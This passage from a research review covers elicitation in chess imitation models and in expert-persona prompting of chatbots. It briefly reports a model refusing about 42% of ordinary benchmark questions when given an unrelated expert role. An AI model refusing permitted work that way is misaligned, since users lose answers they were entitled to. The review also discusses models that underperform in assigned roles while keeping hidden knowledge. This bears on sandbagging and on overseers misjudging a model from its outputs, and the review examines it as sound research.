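Other chess models make it doubtful that 1500 is a natural limit. Maia is a family of nine networks, each trained on games by Lichess players in one narrow rating band between 1100 and 2000. The network trained on players rated 1100 to 1200 played at about 1500, which gave Zhang and Malach the idea for their work. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report that all nine networks play better than the players they learned from, and compare the weakest to a committee of 1100-rated players whose individual mistakes average out.

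In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), a separate team, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, estimated the strongest Maia's rating at 2138 when it played people rated about 2500. That would put it above the players it imitates, who are rated 1900 to 2000, though the figure is rough. In the same study, another network's estimated rating rose by more than 400 points when it faced stronger opponents.

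The Maia networks also show that people share many of their mistakes. When a player makes a serious blunder, Maia predicts that exact blunder more than a quarter of the time. Anderson and colleagues show a position with a tempting but wrong pawn move that, according to their networks, players stop making at a rating of around 1500. A model of weaker players at temperature zero would make that move every time. However, *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) found that any two of the Maia networks choose the same move in 65% to 79% of positions. So weak and fairly strong players usually have the same favourite move, as the vote requires, but in a good many positions their favourites differ.

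A simpler explanation is that something held back all three ChessFormers, since they all ended up near 1500 whatever the rating cap on their training games. Their published settings list 100,000 training steps but a learning-rate schedule that runs to 400,000, so they may have stopped while still improving. Training the same kind of model on players rated up to 1900 would help settle this. If it also ended up near 1500, the training would probably be the cause.

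The ChessFormer capped at 1500 was not limited by its size. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, played a new chess model with 210 million parameters against several older ones, 200 games each, with both sides always choosing their most probable legal move. The new model beat the ChessFormer by a margin worth 363 rating points, but Chess-GPT by only 166. Chess-GPT, which has the same number of parameters as the ChessFormer but learned from Lichess games in general, is therefore about 200 points stronger, because of better players in its data, better training or both.

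Models that imitate strong players, by contrast, can play worse than those players. Zhang and Jacob's team trained a network called Allie on 91 million human games of all levels. When they told Allie to play like someone rated 2500 and always took its most probable move, it performed at only 2260 against opponents of that rating. It reached 2528 when they added a search that explored about 50 continuations per move on average and judged them by what Allie had learned from human games. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, had already found in chess and Go that adding search to an imitator makes it both stronger and better at predicting human moves.

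Badanin found a similar limit when fine-tuning copies of a model on the games of 14 individual top players. Thirteen of the copies became better at predicting their player's moves, but none became clearly stronger. The starting model was rated 1890 on a scale set by Stockfish, and all the copies stayed within 40 points of that.

A likely reason is that a strong player's move depends on calculating several moves ahead, and a network that answers in one step can learn the style more easily than the calculation. The network then makes mistakes of its own, which averaging the players can't remove. These mistakes outweigh the ones that averaging does remove when the network imitates strong players, but not when it imitates weak ones.

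### Specialists and combinations

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for ways a model could outperform its sources other than by removing their errors. They invented a world of fictional people and places, so that a model couldn't already know anything about it, and had simulated experts write short paragraphs about it that included some false claims.

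They first tested the vote, which they call skill denoising. They trained a small model, GPT-2, on data from 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes. At temperature zero, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

Their second route, skill selection, drops the assumption that all experts are equally likely to answer every question. Take two experts, a and b. Let g(a|x) be the probability that a text about x comes from a, and let r_x(f_a) be the average reward of a's answers on x. An exact imitator can beat both experts only if

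E[(r_x(f_a) − r_x(f_b)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

For a model to beat every expert it imitates, those who know more about a subject must, on balance, also write more about it, as the doctor and the mechanic do. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because it also holds when one expert knows more and writes more about every subject, and the model can't beat that expert.

In the experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert only 1% or 10% of the total. The model's accuracy came close to 100% when there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about what they knew. It fell as the experts wrote more about things they didn't know.

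Selection can correct a shared misconception if the people who know better write more about the subject. Cunningham points out that a model trained on what people write will answer questions about bugs like an entomologist, but questions about astrology like an astrologer. Conspiracy theories have the same problem because the people who write most about them are often believers. This fits the TruthfulQA results, in which larger models repeated popular myths more often.

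Chess also provides some evidence of selection. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes a system that combines ten copies of a chess model, each fine-tuned on one grandmaster's games, using a learned component that weights the copies differently depending on the position. The system scored up to 3 points higher than a single network made by averaging the copies' parameters. On the same scale, the individual copies scored between 57.8 and 65.6. The system also played better than versions whose copies were trained on randomly mixed games, so the gain depended on differences between the players.

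The hardest route is skill generalization, in which the model answers a question that none of its sources could. For example, one expert might know where a person was born, and another might know which language people speak there. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on the separate facts and on 80,000 examples that each combined two facts from a single expert's area. They then tested whether it could combine facts from different experts.

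The model knew nearly all the separate facts, but it answered only 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a shortcut that needs no reasoning. Varying the wording of the training text raised the model's accuracy to 37%. When the model could write out the intermediate step, its accuracy was more than 60%. Writing out the step turns the task into one of selection, because once the model has named the birthplace, it only has to recall a fact that some expert knew.

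A label such as "excellent" can't supply this kind of combination. The experiment shows that a model trained only by imitation can combine facts this way, though unreliably unless it writes out its reasoning. The model had seen many examples of facts being joined, so it didn't invent the method. Abreu and colleagues say their framework leaves out "skill discovery", where a model would acquire an ability that none of its sources had.

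Cunningham suggests how imitation might lead to such a discovery. In a hypothetical example, a model is trained on many astronomical observations containing a pattern that no astronomer has noticed. The model should answer as an astronomer would, errors included, when asked where Venus will be on a certain date, but it might follow the true pattern when asked to complete a record of where someone observed Venus on that date. In 2023, Cunningham knew of no clear real case.

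### Voting among supervisors

The ChessFormers had no strong players to imitate, so their extra skill can't have come from a hidden expert. It came from the combined play of many weaker players, and changing the sampling temperature was enough to bring it out. This is elicitation, since the network was identical at both temperatures. But it gives little support to the latent-expertise view as people usually mean it, because even a strict average-persona view allows for individual players' errors to cancel out.

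The result is encouraging for supervision when people's mistakes are random. Given enough labels, even a single labeller who has a 70% chance of getting each yes-or-no question right could train a model that answers them all correctly at temperature zero.

Voting would not remove a misconception that the labellers share, as in the earlier worked example, and neither would hiring more labellers. Disagreement among the labellers suggests there are errors to average out, but agreement is harder to interpret, because people agree both when they know the answer and when they share a misconception.

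Post-training can also narrow the range of people a model imitates. Cunningham notes that fine-tuning on answers from paid raters gives more weight to a particular group, mostly non-experts, and might make the model lose some of the specialist knowledge it had picked up elsewhere. Asking raters to judge answers instead of writing them avoids part of this problem. In one experiment Cunningham cites, readers preferred summaries from a model trained on such judgments to human-written ones 70% of the time. This may overstate the model's ability, because the human writers may not have been aiming for what the readers were told to look for.

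## What a chess model knows when it plays like a beginner

A model that imitates players of every level has to play badly when the players in a game seem weak. When it does, its internal activity may contain less information about the board, such as whether a queen is under attack. Or the information may be there without affecting the move, in which case weak play understates what the model could do, and a small change might bring out better moves. Chess lets researchers tell these possibilities apart because a program can check whether a queen is under attack and an engine can rate the move.

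### A network that estimates its players' strength

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two networks to predict the next character in records of 16 million Lichess games. The larger one has 16 layers and 50 million parameters. The training data contained only the moves, not the rules or the players' ratings, yet 99.8% of the larger network's moves were legal.

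A probe on this network's internal activity identified the contents of a square with 99.6% accuracy. To test whether the network used this information, Karvonen chose a piece it was about to move and subtracted the pattern for that piece from the network's internal activity, leaving the game record unchanged. The edit raised the share of the network's moves that would be legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92%.

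Strong and weak players choose different moves, so estimating a player's strength helps a model predict the next move. Karvonen first trained a probe to estimate White's rating from the network's activity between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, but most of the players were rated between 1550 and 1900, and a probe on an untrained network was off by only 215. Karvonen therefore set a clearer task, distinguishing players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, against 69.3% for an untrained network of the same size. Some clues to a player's strength are evidently present even in an untrained network's activity, but training the network made the probe considerably more accurate.

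### Adding a skill vector

Karvonen then used this information to change how the network played. At each layer, the network's activity is a list of 512 numbers. Karvonen averaged these lists over 2,000 games by strong players, did the same for 2,000 games by weak players, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, v, is a skill vector. Adding it changes the activity x at a layer to

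x' = x + αv

where α sets the strength of the change. This is an example of steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector to its internal activity. In the larger network, Karvonen added the vector at layers 11 to 15 for every character of the game, with α at 0.1. A negative α makes the network play worse. If α is too large in either direction, the network produces illegal moves and random characters, so Karvonen kept it small enough for over 98% of moves to stay legal.

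The networks played 5,000 games in each condition against Stockfish at its weakest setting, which Karvonen rates at about 1300. Some games began normally and others with 20 random moves. A draw counts as half a win.

| | No vector | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal opening | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, scrambled opening | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, normal opening | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
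| 8 layers, scrambled opening | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The vector improved the larger network's play by the equivalent of about 230 rating points after a scrambled opening, but only about 23 after a normal one. It more likely restored ability that the scrambled opening had suppressed than added new chess skill, which should have helped in both cases. The 20 random moves look like the work of very weak players, and the network probably continues the game as such players would, much as Codex wrote more bugs after buggy code. Karvonen's skill probe classed 99.4% of 4,000 scrambled games as weak play. After a normal opening there would be little ability to restore, and Karvonen points out that the training games, with an average rating of 1690, were already better than the network could play.

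The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The probe was trained on real games and could only output "weak" or "strong", so its classifications of scrambled games are less reliable than 99.4% suggests. Scrambled positions are also unfamiliar to the network, and some are probably lost before its first move, so nobody knows what win rate would result from fully restoring its skill. Still, this explanation accounts for the large difference between the two kinds of opening better than the idea that the network gained new skill.

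### One network with eleven ratings

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens to a network's information about the board when it plays weakly, which Karvonen's experiment doesn't show. It studied Maia-2 (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024), which replaced the nine Maia networks with a single network that takes the players' ratings as an input, sorted into 11 bands from below 1100 to 2000 and above. Its successor, Maia-3 (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026, *Chessformer*), predicts human moves better, matching 57.1% of them on a common test compared with 52.0% for Maia-2. But Maia-2's design suits the question, because changing the stated rating can change the move while the board and the network's parameters stay the same.

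Jiao and colleagues looked for positions where the rating makes a clear difference. They ran Maia-2 at all 11 rating settings on Lichess positions that Stockfish had evaluated, and kept those where Maia-2 switches only once as the rating rises, from a worse move to Stockfish's best move. Of these, they kept the 1.15 million where the move at the lowest setting is a blunder, meaning it lowers the chance of winning by more than ten percentage points.

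They also wrote rules for 172 yes-or-no concepts that a program can check on the current board. Most concern a single square, for example whether the piece on e4 has more attackers than defenders. Others cover forks, pins, open files and the safety of the king and queen. In 93.6% of the selected positions, the weak move mishandles at least one concept that the strong move handles correctly.

Probes find this information about as reliably at low ratings as at high ones, which is evidence that playing at a low rating does not remove it. Jiao and colleagues trained a separate probe for every concept at every rating, on equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so that guessing would score 50%. The probes averaged about 96%, and a typical concept's accuracy varied across ratings by a standard deviation of only 0.57 percentage points. The model also stored the information in much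 the same way across ratings, since probes trained at the highest setting still scored about 93% at the lowest.

### Better moves from the same internal activity

Next, the researchers tried to get Maia-2 to play better moves at low rating settings. Its output layer turns the network's final internal state, a list of 1,024 numbers, into a score for each possible move. They froze the rest of the network and retrained this layer to choose the best move at every rating. They did this separately for each of 71 concepts that had enough suitable positions, and tested the results on positions left out of training.

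They also tried steering Maia-2. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. They then amplified the features that best indicated a given concept by a factor of 2 to 20 and, as a control, did the same to random features. The figures below are the share of positions in which Maia-2 chose the best move.

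| Stated rating | Unchanged | Random features | Concept features | Retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Retraining nearly closed the gap between weak and strong settings. The new layer might have learned a way of decoding that was specific to the states low ratings produce, so the researchers also trained a version using only states from the highest setting. It still reached 80.0% in the lowest band. The information needed for the better move must therefore appear in much the same form at the lowest and highest settings.

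This also suggests why the original layer blundered. Training rewarded it for reproducing beginners' mistakes, so it had to use whatever in the internal state indicates a low rating. Training a layer only on the best moves doesn't reward it for using that information.

### How much the researchers supplied

The way the researchers selected positions makes the rise from 14.4% to 82.8% look larger than it is. They chose positions where Maia-2 blunders at the lowest of the 11 settings, so accuracy there started at zero, and the 14.4% comes entirely from the next setting up, which is in the same band. They also chose positions where the highest setting finds the best move, and trained the new layer to choose that move. These choices are reasonable for studying the effect of the rating, but the result doesn't cover positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at every setting. Retraining on those would be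 a useful further test.

The choice of training positions also helped the retrained layers. Jiao and colleagues trained each layer only on positions where one known concept was present, the best move dealt with it and the weak move didn't. For example, they trained the layer for threats to e4 only on positions where responding to that threat was right. This training never required judging whether something else on the board was more urgent, which may be a large part of what a beginner can't do. On positions where other concepts mattered, the retrained layers did worse on average than the original layer in every band from 1200 up. The researchers take this as a sign that retraining brought out knowledge of particular concepts and not a generally stronger player. It also means that the 82.8% doesn't measure how well Maia-2 could play a whole game. Steering had the same help, since the researchers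 amplified the features for a concept they knew would decide the move.

Another doubt is that probes may detect information the network doesn't use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help. Probes could still tell past from present in new sentences about 80% of the time, almost as well as in networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the ready-made word representations the networks started with. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also warns that a network may carry "leftover" information that later steps never use.

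Maia-2's design makes such leftovers likely. The first part of the network analyses the board without the rating, which enters only in two later blocks. Those blocks add to the earlier result instead of replacing it, so facts about attacks and defences can pass through whether or not they affect the move. In a language model, by contrast, if a prompt describes a beginner before asking a question, the description can affect every step of processing the question. Stable probes in Maia-2 are therefore weak evidence about what a chatbot retains when it plays a beginner.

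The steering result is better evidence that the information can affect the move. Amplifying the right features raised accuracy in the lowest rating band by 28 points, compared with two points for random features. The probes' accuracy hardly changed. Jiao and colleagues don't claim that Maia-2 normally adapts to ratings by turning these features up and down, or that unused knowledge is the whole explanation.

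Some knowledge seems to fade at low ratings. In earlier probes of Maia-2, Tang and colleagues found that Stockfish's overall evaluation was easier to read from the network's activity at higher ratings. Simpler facts, such as whether a player has both bishops or can capture the opponent's queen, were equally easy to read at every rating. *Playing Dumb* includes both of these simpler facts among its 172 concepts but not the overall evaluation, because it leaves out anything that requires looking ahead. So when Maia-2 plays like a beginner, it seems to still represent which pieces are under attack while its evaluation of who is winning gets worse, or at least harder to read.

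A narrower version of the central finding still holds despite these doubts. When Maia-2 is set to a low rating, its internal state often contains enough information to find the best move, once someone has identified the kind of threat that matters. Anyone who judged the network by its moves at that rating would underestimate it.

### The same gap in language models

Language models also seem to have information that their answers don't show. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured knowledge of a fact by how often a scoring method ranks a right answer above a wrong one. It compared scores based on a model's output probabilities with scores from a probe on its internal activity. The test had about 1,700 questions, such as who a person married or which company made a product.

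The probe ranked answers better in all three open models they tested, by an average of 40% in relative terms, ranging from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. In 9% of the questions, the probe put the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. Such answers are hard to classify under Li and Liu's distinction between drawing out an ability and creating one, because the model would practically never give them however often someone asked, but it contains enough information for the probe to identify them. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy by only 12% in relative terms over the model's usual answer, partly because the right answer was often not among them.

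*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) casts doubt on how well such probes can detect truth. It found that a model's internal activity mainly reflects whether the model is recalling something it has stored, rather than whether the answer is correct. When a strong association leads a model to a wrong answer, its internal processing is nearly the same as when it recalls a fact. A probe might therefore detect guesses but miss a well-learned misconception.

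Chatbots that play beginners sometimes show that they know more than their role allows. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska's *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) examines 130 conversations in which teachers practised on simulated schoolchildren, each with a set list of skills and misconceptions. The researchers chose only conversations with at least one lapse from the assigned profile, so the study doesn't show how common lapses are. In a subtraction exercise, 66.9% of the lapses involved knowledge or methods that the child was not supposed to have. When the researchers recreated the situations, more capable models generally repeated such lapses less often. If a model plays a beginner convincingly, that is therefore poor evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

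### The strongest players in the data

None of this shows a chess model exceeding the best people it learned from. *Playing Dumb* always targeted a move that Maia-2 already finds when imitating players rated 2000 and above, so success meant getting it to find the same move when imitating lower-rated players. Even with the skill vector, the results of Karvonen's larger network correspond to a rating of about 1470, below the average of 1690 for its training games, though the two scales are not strictly comparable.

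Asking for a higher rating doesn't solve this. Zhang and colleagues told Allie to play at 2500, but without search it played well below that level. Maia-3 represents a rating as a blend of two learned vectors, one for 0 and one for 5000, so a user could ask it to play like someone rated 4000, but there are no human games at that level for it to learn from. To get a stronger engine, Monroe and colleagues trained the same kind of network on games that Leela Chess Zero had played against itself using search. With that network, Leela beat Stockfish in several tournaments.

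The ChessFormers surpassed the players they imitated by averaging out those players' mistakes. A skill vector instead moves the network towards the play of a stronger group already in the data.

Karvonen's vector is promising for a weak supervisor because making it only requires knowing which games strong players played. A beginner could identify those games from a list of ratings, without being able to explain a single good move. Retraining Maia-2's output layer requires knowing the best move in every training position, which Jiao and colleagues got from an engine. But the vector, like quality labels, still only works if some people are already good at the task.

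## Telling a chatbot that it is an expert

Chatbots have no rating setting like Maia-2's, but many users try to get the same effect by opening a prompt with a sentence such as "You are a world-class expert in physics". *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all suggested such prompts. If a chatbot has learned what experts know but usually answers like a less expert writer, these prompts should make it more accurate. In most tests they make little difference, while prompts that suggest ignorance often lower accuracy.

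### Experts compared with non-experts

An early result looked encouraging. In *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) gave two chatbots, Vicuna and ChatGPT, questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from school to professional level. They asked each model which answer it would choose if it were, for example, a high school computer science expert. Both models did best as an expert in the exact subject, worse as an expert in a related subject and worst as an expert in an unrelated field.

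This doesn't show that the expert role improved on the models' usual answers, because every prompt included a role. Suppose a model scores 60% on chemistry questions with no role, 60% as a chemist and 55% as a historian. The chemist role beats the historian role without improving on the score with no role. Salewski and colleagues also tried four neutral roles, such as "student" and "average person". But "average person" is still a role and may lower accuracy. Even so, ChatGPT did as well in the neutral roles as it did as an expert in a related subject.

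Another early study, *ExpertPrompting* (2023), did include a prompt without a role, and used GPT-4 to judge the quality of the answers. GPT-4 preferred those written in a detailed expert role, but they were also longer, at 138 words on average against 108, and AI judges tend to favour long answers. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) measured accuracy on reasoning tests instead, and found that the same technique raised it by only 1% on average, which could easily be due to chance.

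### With and without a role

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested open chatbots from four families on 2,410 MMLU questions, giving them either one of 162 roles or no role. Most of the roles were occupations, and the rest were relationships such as "mother" or "friend". No role made the models significantly more accurate overall, and some made them less accurate. The models were more accurate with roles from the same field as the question than with other roles, but only by about 0.4 percentage points.

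For almost every question, at least one of the 162 roles led to the right answer, and choosing the best role for each question would have raised accuracy considerably. But this is weak evidence of hidden expertise, because with that many attempts at a multiple-choice question, at least one will often be right by luck. Zheng and colleagues also trained classifiers to choose a good role in advance, and most did little better than picking one at random.

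However, roles do have some effect beyond noise. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) compared 162 roles with 30 rewordings of "a helpful assistant". In all seven models tested, changing the role changed the results more than rewording "a helpful assistant" did.

Basil and colleagues used harder questions, 198 from GPQA Diamond and 300 from MMLU-Pro. GPQA Diamond covers biology, physics and chemistry, and people with PhDs in the relevant field score 65% on it. MMLU-Pro offers ten possible answers to each question instead of MMLU's four. Six models from OpenAI and Google answered every question 25 times under each prompt, at temperature 1.

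On GPQA Diamond, no expert role reliably improved any model's accuracy, even when the expertise matched the question. Three other roles suggested ignorance: a layperson, a young child and a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese. All three lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini, and the toddler role also lowered that of GPT-4o. But the young child role raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash by almost ten points, which none of the usual explanations would predict. Basil and colleagues call this a quirk of that model.

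On MMLU-Pro, expert roles gave no significant gain in five of the six models, and there were nine significant losses. The exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did better in five expert roles. It gained 8.9 points as an engineering expert, though the true gain could plausibly be about 3 to 15 points. The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gain. When told it was an expert in an unrelated field, it refused to answer in about 42% of attempts, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise.

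Every prompt in this experiment, including the baseline without a role, came with an instruction that began "You are a very intelligent assistant". The experiment therefore measured what an expert role adds to a model that has already been called intelligent.

### Favourite colours and the type of task

The broadest test, *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), found some gains. It ran nine open chatbots, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. An expert role left accuracy unchanged or improved it on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. A general role such as "an expert in math" had no significant effect on average.

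Roles written for the individual question did help. A second model read each question and named a suitable expert, either broadly (an expert in ancient history) or more narrowly (an expert in Minoan civilization). With roles at the middle level of detail, Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of the tasks and got worse on none. Part of this gain may have come from the second model's interpretation of the question, because a role such as "an expert in properties of the ceiling function" also indicates which mathematics the problem requires.

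Luz de Araujo and colleagues also told models irrelevant details about themselves, such as that their name was Gustavo or their favourite colour was green. These details lowered accuracy on average, in some cases by almost 30 points. The main measure used the worst result among twelve names or six colours, so it overstates the effect of a typical name or colour. But if a favourite colour consistently lowers accuracy, that is hard to explain by the kind of writer the model is imitating.

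The effect also depends on what the test measures. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that a role description of about five tokens lowered accuracy on MMLU from 71.6% to 68.0%, and one of about 150 tokens lowered it to 66.3%. On open-ended tasks, where another model graded the answers out of 10, expert roles raised science scores by 0.60 but lowered coding scores by 0.65. Each category had only ten questions, so these differences are uncertain. The role of "safety monitor" had a clearer effect, with the model refusing 70.9% of attempts to trick it, up from 53.2%.

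Hu and colleagues suggest that a role strengthens habits learned in post-training, such as following a format or refusing harmful requests, but interferes with the recall of facts from pre-training. Some of their results may instead reflect how they scored answers. Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.3% on social science questions without a role and 21.8% with one, below the roughly 25% it would have scored by always choosing the same letter. They had no matching expert for these questions, so the role was a long description of a capable and helpful assistant. The same description lowered the same model's score by only six points on a mixed set of other subjects. They scored each answer by the probability the model gave to the letters A to D, so the description may have disturbed the choice of letter without affecting the model's knowledge.

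Some more recent evidence favours expert roles. Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, tested four sizes of the chatbot Qwen3 on MMLU. An English expert role made almost no difference to the three smaller models, but it raised the accuracy of the largest, with 32 billion parameters, by only 1.5 points, from 84.1% to 85.6%. That model improved in 34 subjects and got worse in 14. Zhuang and colleagues think a role helps only if the model understands the role and its field well. This would explain why the gain grew with size, although Zheng and colleagues had found no such pattern.

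### Strong and weak students

The clearest comparison of high and low roles comes from Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*. They had seven chatbots answer 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K with no role, as a middle school student who is good at mathematics, and as one who is bad at it. They ran each condition three times.

| | No role | Strong student | Weak student |
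|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.0% | 78.0% | 46.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.6% | 94.0% | 79.3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 76.7% | 78.7% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.6% | 96.0% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 97.0% | 79.3% |
| Claude 3.5 | 99.0% | 97.7% | 74.0% |
| o1 | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The strong-student role never raised a model's score by more than three points, while the weak-student role lowered it by up to 28.7. The small gains were partly inevitable in four of the models, because a model that scores 97% or 99% without a role can barely improve. But Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo could have gained more than 20 points and gained only two or three.

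The two instructions were not symmetrical either. The weak role included an instruction to make realistic mistakes as well as a description of the student, so a model that made mistakes was doing what it was told. When Senthil Kumar and colleagues first described the student only as above or below average, the outputs were identical. The layperson role in *Playing Pretend* is better evidence that a description alone can lower accuracy, because it only described the model as having no special training in the subject.

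Telling a chatbot to play a weaker student doesn't reliably lower its accuracy, though. OpenAI's o1 wrote differently as a weak student but still got 99% of the problems right. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) gave a reading test to six chatbots playing fifth-graders. They scored between 95.6% and 98.5%, while real pupils scored 68.7%. So a role can lower a chatbot's accuracy a great deal, sometimes doesn't affect it, and seldom raises it by much.

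### Why it is easier to lower accuracy than to raise it

One explanation is that post-training has already made the model imitate competent writers, so an expert role adds little. Senthil Kumar and colleagues favour this view because scores with the strong-student role were so close to those without a role. It would also fit evidence that the model's internal representation of the Assistant, the persona whose turns a chatbot writes, is close to those of professional personas.

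The earlier worked example shows how this would produce the asymmetry. Experts in it are right 90% of the time and typical writers 40%. Suppose a base model gives experts 10% of the weight, post-training raises this to 95%, and a role moves all the weight to one kind of writer. If the model draws its answers at random, its accuracy will be:

| | No role | Expert role | Typical writer's role |
|---|---|---|---|
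| Base model | 45% | 90% | 40% |
| Post-trained model | 87.5% | 90% | 40% |

The post-trained model can gain at most 2.5 points but lose up to 47.5, and these limits are nearly reversed for the base model. So if this explanation is right, expert prompts should help base models much more than they help chatbots.

Many of the tests could have missed such a gain. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues; Hu and colleagues; and Zhuang and colleagues all used each model's most probable answer. When writers make different errors, that answer may already be right, and then giving experts more weight can't improve it. But Basil and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1, where a shift toward experts should show up, and they found no reliable gain either.

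Another explanation is that a role changes how a model writes but not what it knows. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open questions with and without expert roles. An AI judge then rated the answers out of 5. A general expert role raised the rating for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered the clarity rating from 4.90 to 4.72, while accuracy stayed at 4.05. More specific roles made the answers even deeper and less clear, and slightly less accurate. A supervisor who can't check the facts could easily mistake this depth for greater knowledge.

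This explanation can also account for the wrong answers given in the low roles. A change of tone alone shouldn't produce them, but someone who knows an answer can pretend not to. Pretending can't help someone find an answer they don't know, so if roles affect only the acting, an expert prompt should make a base model sound more professional without making it more accurate.

A role may also distract the model. This would explain why favourite colours lower accuracy and why long descriptions did more damage than short ones in the MMLU tests of Hu and colleagues. In two of their five main models, accuracy fell sharply with the matching expert role, and by a similar amount on average across all twelve roles. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, fell from 68.4% to 46.3% with matching roles and to 49.1% on average. Kim, Yang and Jung (2024), in *Persona is a Double-edged Sword*, also blame distraction for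 Llama 3's losses on seven of twelve reasoning tests. Zhuang and colleagues saw an extreme case when they wrote the expert role in Khmer. It meant the same as the English one, but Llama3-8B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 61.1% to 33.3%.

Distraction can't be the whole explanation. Basil and colleagues found that roles did more harm the more ignorance they implied. If roles were only a distraction, the harm shouldn't depend on how much knowledge they implied. Zhuang and colleagues also found that, in the smallest Qwen3 model, a longer description usually did less harm on subjects where a short role had lowered accuracy. In a base model, distraction should make an expert role about as harmful as irrelevant text of the same length. The harm might be smaller than in a chatbot, since Hu and colleagues found larger losses on MMLU in models trained more to follow instructions.

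The evidence on chatbots suggests that all three explanations are partly right. Distraction best explains the small drops in performance when a chatbot is told it is an expert, and the change of tone best explains why its answers can seem deeper without being more accurate. Post-training may also have already drawn out most of the competence that an expert prompt could, but only tests on base models can show whether it has.

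### The missing test on base models

Searches of arXiv, where most research on language models appears, found no study that compares the accuracy of a model's base and post-trained versions when both get the same expert prompts. The nearest is *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026), which tested whether models in different roles reproduce 141 known differences between groups of people. Base models got the direction right for 53.5% to 69.9% of the differences. Post-training clearly changed this share in only one of seven model families, Llama-3.1, where it raised it by 16 percentage points. So most of a model's ability to vary its answers by role doesn't seem to come from post-training, but the study didn't measure expertise.

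The base-model results in earlier sections give little reason to expect a large gain from an expert prompt. The "Professor Smith" prompt mostly made GPT-3 decline to answer, and naming a reliable-sounding website hardly helped a model that had not trained with such labels. But Codex wrote better code after examples of good code.

The difference may be that examples are better evidence of skill than a claim to have it. Anyone can call themselves an expert. If real experts did so only twice as often as typical writers, then in the worked example the claim would raise the weight on experts from 10% to about 18%, and the base model's accuracy only from 45% to 49%. An expert prompt might therefore have little effect on a base model, even if the model has learned what experts know.

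Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, would suit the missing experiment because its developers released versions from four stages: after pre-training, fine-tuning, training on preferences and reinforcement learning. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) compared the advice these four versions give, but the base model received its questions in a different format from the others, so any difference could come from the format as well as the training.

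A better experiment would give all four versions the same questions in the same plain text, and test the chat format separately. Each version would answer with no role, as an expert in the question's subject, as an expert in an unrelated subject, as a beginner, and after irrelevant text of the same length as the role descriptions. The role should also appear in a form found in ordinary documents, such as a note that a professor of chemistry completed the following exam. Another condition would put several correctly solved problems before the question, with a control in which the solutions contain mistakes. The researchers should record the probability of every possible answer and also let the models write out their solutions, to distinguish a change in knowledge from a preference for the letter A.

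If the expert prompt helped the base model much more than the irrelevant text did, and the gain shrank with each stage of training, this would be good evidence that post-training does much of what the prompt was meant to do. The evidence would be stronger if the base model with the prompt came close to the finished chatbot's accuracy. If even the solved problems didn't help, the base model might lack the competence, or it might have competence that no prompt of this kind can reach. A small amount of fine-tuning would be the natural next test.

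## Fine-tuning on a thousand examples and the superficial alignment hypothesis

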